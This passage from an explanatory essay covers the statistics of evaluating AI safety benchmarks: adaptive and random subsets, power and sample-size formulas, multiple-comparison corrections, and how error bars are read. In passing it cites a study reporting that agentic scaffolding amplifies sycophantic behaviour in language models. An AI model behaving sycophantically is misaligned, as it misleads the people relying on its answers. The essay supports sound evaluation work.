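| Suite | Full size | Items needed by adaptive selection | Fixed subset of that size | Random subset of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
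| AIR-Bench 2024 (adversarial prompts) | 5,694 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (attacks written by people) | 1,000 | 51 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (hazardous biology knowledge) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench (multiple choice) | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Rankings therefore changed little on most suites even when many items were removed, though not always because the remaining items were carefully selected. Random items did as well as selected ones on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items were enough. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items reached 0.93, compared with 0.94 for adaptive selection.

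A correlation of 0.90 is a loose standard for comparing close models. If a subset swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on through all ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. If the safest model dropped to fourth place and the next three each moved up one, it would be 0.93. A ranking is also weak evidence of absolute safety. If a model passed six random AIR-Bench prompts, its failure rate on the full suite could still be as high as 39%, the 95% upper bound from the exact form of the rule of three.

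Good rank agreement also does not show that a subset preserves the size of the gaps between models. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates separate models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of the 77 models score above 95%, they place scores of 95.7% and 99.9% nearly five units of ability apart. But the ability scale stretches differences near 100% without adding evidence about them. A score of 99.9% on 1,000 items means one failure, so the second model's position depends heavily on a single result and on the prior.

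The tests also divided existing models at random, which is the easier of the two situations that Zhang and colleagues studied. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that the item parameters describe the models they tested and aren't fixed properties of the items. For their fixed subsets, they discarded items on which practically all models had the same result. This saves money when ranking those models, but the subset can't show that a new model complies with a discarded request that every earlier model refused, a failure that a safety team would particularly want to find before release.

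### Screening, tracking and published comparisons

Subsets are well suited to screening because a failure can stop a bad model early. If a model fails 30% of requests, 20 unrelated random items will almost certainly include a failure, and failures on carefully chosen items count too. If the model fails only 2% of requests, the 20 items will include a failure just a third of the time, so a model that passes the screen should still be tested on the full suite.

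The best evidence for adaptive selection is in tracking one model during training, at least in pretraining. Developers test the same model many times, so the work of fitting the item parameters is spread over many tests, and successive versions usually resemble one another. Safety training can change the pattern of failures faster than pretraining does. Developers who use the subset to choose training data or pick the best version will also tend to improve the subset's score more than the suite's. Testing the model on a fresh random sample of the suite from time to time would show whether the two scores have diverged.

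For a published comparison, developers should run the full suite if they can. Otherwise, they should drop rewordings before they drop scenarios, draw the subset at random, give both models the same items and compute the clustered standard error as usual. AIPW may narrow the interval a little. A subset chosen using old results, even one with a high rank correlation, can't support a claim that a new model is one or two points safer.

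## How large a difference a suite can detect

Before running a suite or a subset of one, an evaluator can calculate whether it is large enough to detect a difference that matters. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. The calculation requires an estimate of how noisy the comparison will be, usually based on earlier models' results.

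### The sample-size formula

If an evaluator calls a gap significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, a true gap of exactly that size will be detected only half the time, which is a power of 50%. Reaching 80% power requires a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time. The smallest detectable difference at 80% power, δ, is therefore 2.80 standard errors, the same multiple that Kotawala used to decide which gaps on MMLU-Pro were resolved.

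Miller combines this with the paired standard error and the split between item choice and reply noise. Let ω² be the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' average scores. Let σ²(A) and σ²(B) be the models' reply variances, and *K* the number of runs per item. Then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ²(A)/*K* + σ²(B)/*K* ) / δ²

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( ( ω² + σ²(A)/*K* + σ²(B)/*K* ) / *n* ).

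Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no reply noise, so detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 independent items. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items. The second example has 198 items and a reply variance of 1/6 for each model. Going from one run per item to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

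Both examples contain a small error. Miller derives 1/9 for two models whose item scores are uniform between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but the variance of the difference is then 1/12. (A correlation of one third would give 1/9.) With 1/12, the first answer is 727 items, and the gap in the second example falls from 12.9 points to 6.8. Evaluators rarely know ω² that precisely, so his advice about 1,000 items still seems reasonable.

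In the two-model example, the 6-point gap has a standard error of 3.1 points if the requests are independent and 5.8 if they are clustered by scenario. The smallest detectable gap is therefore about 9 points in the first case and about 16 in the second. A new suite with the same variances would need about 210 unrelated requests, or about 150 scenarios in five wordings each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points. Miller's version of the formula for clustered items uses clustered variances. He advises evaluators who estimate these variances from a pilot run to include whole clusters, since a pilot with one item per cluster can't be used to measure how similar items in the same cluster are.

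### Item counts for close models

When each model answers every item once and scores one or zero, the variance in the formula is the share of items on which the two models' scores differ, minus δ². The table gives the number of unrelated items needed for 80% power.

| Share of items on which the models disagree | True gap of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,560 | 380 | |
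| 5% | 3,920 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,690 | 3,920 | 620 |

Detecting a given gap takes fewer items when two models are similar, because they disagree less often, but the gaps between similar models are usually smaller too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a halving of the harm rate as the improvement that safety reports most often claim. Suppose the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. If the new model fails on half of the requests that the old one failed on and on no others, detecting the improvement takes about 1,560 independent items. If the two models' failures are independent of each other, it takes about 4,670.

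AdvBench, with 520 requests, is far too small for this even in the easier case. The models would disagree on 2.6 requests on average, but the exact McNemar test cannot reach significance with fewer than six disagreements. Six or more would occur about 5% of the time.

Some evaluations of agents now publish the smallest difference they can reliably detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-use agents leak private information, gives 11.7 points for its main test of 117 cases and 17.2 points for a second test of 50, both at 80% power. Readers can therefore see that a 5-point difference in leakage would probably have gone undetected. The paper's three types of failure have only 18 to 75 cases each, so it describes the differences between types without testing them statistically.

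### Low power and exaggerated gaps

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning about low statistical power in language-processing research. They collected 57 claims of improved accuracy from 14 papers that used GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. They estimated the smallest detectable improvement over the best existing model by predicting how often a new model's answers would differ from that model's answers.

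| GLUE test | Items | Best accuracy in May 2020 | Smallest detectable gap | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

On the three smallest tests, the average claimed improvement was well below the smallest detectable gap. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. That estimate depends on their predictions of typical improvements and disagreement rates, but even SST-2, which has more items than most safety suites, was too small to reliably detect the gaps researchers claimed.

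Low power also makes significant results misleading, because only an unusually large observed gap can reach significance. In one of Card and colleagues' examples, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one and disagrees with it on 10% of 500 items. Power is about 25%, and the gaps that reach significance average 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and those gaps average 1.1 times the true gap.

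With the clustered standard error of the two-model example, a gap must be at least 11.5 points to be significant. If A's true lead were 2 points, the test would find a significant difference only 6% of the time. Every significant result would overstate the size of the gap at least fivefold, and about one in six would favour B. A developer who publishes only the significant results from such a suite will therefore publish exaggerated differences.

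Card and colleagues advise against using the observed gap to calculate power after a test, because the calculation only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of 50%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a power above 0.99 for a 12.8-point gap, but that figure adds nothing to the fact that the gap was 5.7 standard errors from zero. The paper's calculation that 200 responses per group would detect only fairly large effects is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the observed gap.

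A related mistake is to read a small estimate as evidence of a small effect. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how sensitive judge models are to prompt wording, warns against this. On its relevance task, 13 of 24 individual results were smaller than the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, so the paper bases its main claims on pooled, clustered results.

### What Wang's noise measurements add

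Running the same items repeatedly can lower the smallest detectable gap, but only if reply noise makes up much of the total noise. Wang measured reply noise and the noise from item choice for all pairs of models on each benchmark with repeated runs. For reply noise, he calculated how much each model's scores varied between runs of the same item, averaged this over the items, and added the two models' values. For item choice, he averaged each model's runs on every item and calculated how much the difference between the models varied across items.

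An average over a few runs still contains some reply noise, so Wang subtracts that noise from the second estimate. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with five runs per question, skipping this step produced an error of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Wang found that the total noise in a paired comparison is predictable. With one run per item, the standard error of the gap is usually close to that of a single model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The paired formula gives this value if both models have about the same score and their item scores correlate at 0.5. Wang's explanation is that both models have the same chance of passing any given item, so they differ only through randomness in their replies, and that this chance is near 0% or 100% for most items.

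Multiplying that standard error by 2.8 gives a quick estimate of the smallest gap a suite can detect. At a score of 90%, that gap is about 4.2 points with 400 unrelated items, 2.7 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 10,000. The rule is less accurate when different items are hard for different models, and Wang reports exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which models score near chance.

Averaging can also reduce the smallest detectable gap. On MATH500, where most of the noise comes from replies, ten runs per question would cut it by about half. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the gap was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one run per task, and 3.5 after he averaged each task's results over five successive checkpoints. The share of noise that comes from replies may be different on refusal suites, so their developers should measure it in a pilot before adding runs.

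With enough runs, even a trivial gap between two models becomes statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and the other has a 61% chance. Repeated runs will eventually establish that the second model is better, even though a one-point difference may not matter in practice.

An evaluator with several small suites can also combine their results. Wang suggests adding the *z*-scores and, with equal weights, dividing the sum by the square root of the number of suites. If the same model leads by one standard error on each of four suites, the combined *z* is 2.0, which is just significant. The suites must be independent, but many safety suites are not. For example, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT both contain requests from AdvBench.

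### Testing many categories at once

Safety reports usually compare models on many kinds of harm. If a developer tests 20 independent harm categories at the 5% level and the models do not differ on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Half of the false alarms would be apparent improvements, so the chance of at least one false regression is about 40%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests and requires a p-value below 0.0025. Two other corrections miss fewer real differences. Both start by ranking the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.

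- *Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and accepts only the results before it.
- The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* compares the p-value at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. It finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and accepts that result and all those ranked before it.

Suppose six of the 20 categories have p-values below 0.05.

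| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Holm's method accepts one result and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four because they limit different errors. Holm's keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among accepted results below 5%. Chandrahas offers both in the evalci library and applies them to every comparison the analyst ran, including those the analyst doesn't plan to report.

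Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models in pairs, with a sample size of 100 for each comparison. Holm's strictest threshold raised the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. With 20 harm categories, a test with 80% power at the 5% level would have 41% power at Holm's strictest threshold and would need 1.9 times as many items to return to 80%.

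A safety evaluator may reasonably reject this tradeoff, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, whereas a missed regression can reach users. The evaluator can instead flag every category with a p-value below 0.05, or a looser threshold, then retest the flagged categories on new items and correct for the number retested. At the 0.05 threshold, the first stage will flag an average of one of the 20 categories if none has really changed. The retest needs new items because the original ones would largely reproduce the same chance differences.

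The study of sycophancy in agents reasonably skipped the correction because its main hypothesis was a single pooled test and its six comparisons of individual models were exploratory. The paper also argues that five of the six models agreeing in direction is stronger evidence than any single comparison, but at least five of six would agree 22% of the time if each direction were equally likely.

Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, argues that confidence intervals need no correction for multiple comparisons because they express the uncertainty of an estimate and are not tests. This holds if readers consider each interval separately. If they scan 20 intervals for one that excludes zero, they again face the 64% chance of a false alarm.

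### Overlapping and unlabelled error bars

Checking whether two models' error bars overlap, as many readers do, can miss a significant difference. Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error. Their 95% intervals just touch when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one score, so the gap is about 2.8 of its own standard errors from zero. That gives a p-value of about 0.006, which is the figure in statsforevals. The gap is still significant at the 5% level when the intervals overlap by up to about 29% of their length. If the models answered the same items and their scores correlate at 0.5, the intervals can overlap by half their length and the gap will still be significant.

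Bars of one standard error can instead make a difference look significant when it isn't. When two of them just touch, the p-value for independent scores is 0.16, so even bars with a visible gap between them may not reflect a significant difference. If a chart's bars aren't labeled, two that just touch could mean a p-value of 0.006 (for 95% intervals) or 0.16 (for standard errors). Separate bars for each model also don't show how strongly the two models' results are correlated. A developer who wants to support a comparison should therefore publish the difference in scores with its own interval.

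Scale AI's full leaderboard labels its bars only as a "range", according to statsforevals, and Epoch AI labels its standard errors in just two views of its data. METR's chart of time horizons labels its 95% intervals. statsforevals proposes bars that are solid across the 95% interval and fade out towards the 99.9% limits, so that readers are less likely to treat the end of a bar as a sharp boundary.

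### How many benchmark papers report uncertainty

The same post repeats a widely quoted finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reported this after reviewing papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They searched 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 for keywords and used GPT-4o mini to screen the 2,189 matches. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522 and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

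Bean and colleagues describe the 16.0% in their results as the share of papers that used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare models, but in their recommendations as the share that conducted "any statistical testing". If the first, broader description is accurate, some of those papers may have reported error bars without testing any difference, and the other 84% used neither uncertainty estimates nor tests.

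The finding is narrower than its use suggests, because it covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not later papers that use them. Only about 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about system cards. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Even so, a few points of coding error wouldn't change the conclusion that most of these papers reported no uncertainty. Bean and colleagues ask developers of new benchmarks to state the number of items, justify the statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

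### Fixed thresholds or intervals

Researchers disagree about whether to judge a difference by a fixed threshold, such as a p-value below 0.05. Card and colleagues defend significance tests despite their known flaws. They point out that most papers already claim that a new model beats an old one, which implicitly rejects the hypothesis that the two are equal. They argue that a formal test makes clear what the claim is and what would count against it. A rule fixed in advance also limits the evaluator's freedom. Without one, an evaluator could keep adding items and retesting until the gap is significant, which will eventually happen even if the models are equal.

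Bestgen objects that a significance threshold reduces a continuous measure of evidence to a yes or no, and that a significant difference may be too small to matter. He repeated one study's evaluation of a system that rates the intensity of emotions in tweets, using 20 random divisions of the data. In three of the comparisons between versions of the system, the difference was significant in 3 to 7 of the 20 divisions, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which division they used. The confidence intervals were more consistent, because their lower limits never reached an improvement large enough to matter.

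For a decision, the size of the gap and the probability that it is real are more useful than whether it is statistically significant. In the two-model example, the clustered p-value is 0.30, so the developer cannot justify announcing that A is safer. But with a flat prior on the gap, the same data give a probability of roughly 85% that A is safer. A developer that must deploy one of the two, and has no other reason to prefer either, should choose A. If A were much more expensive to run, the developer would have to weigh the extra cost against an estimated gain of 6 points that could be anywhere from −5.5 to 17.5.

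A public claim needs a stricter standard, because the developer usually chooses which comparisons to announce and benefits from favourable ones. Developers can meet this standard by setting the threshold, the number of items and the list of comparisons before the test, and then publishing every interval, whether or not it excludes zero.
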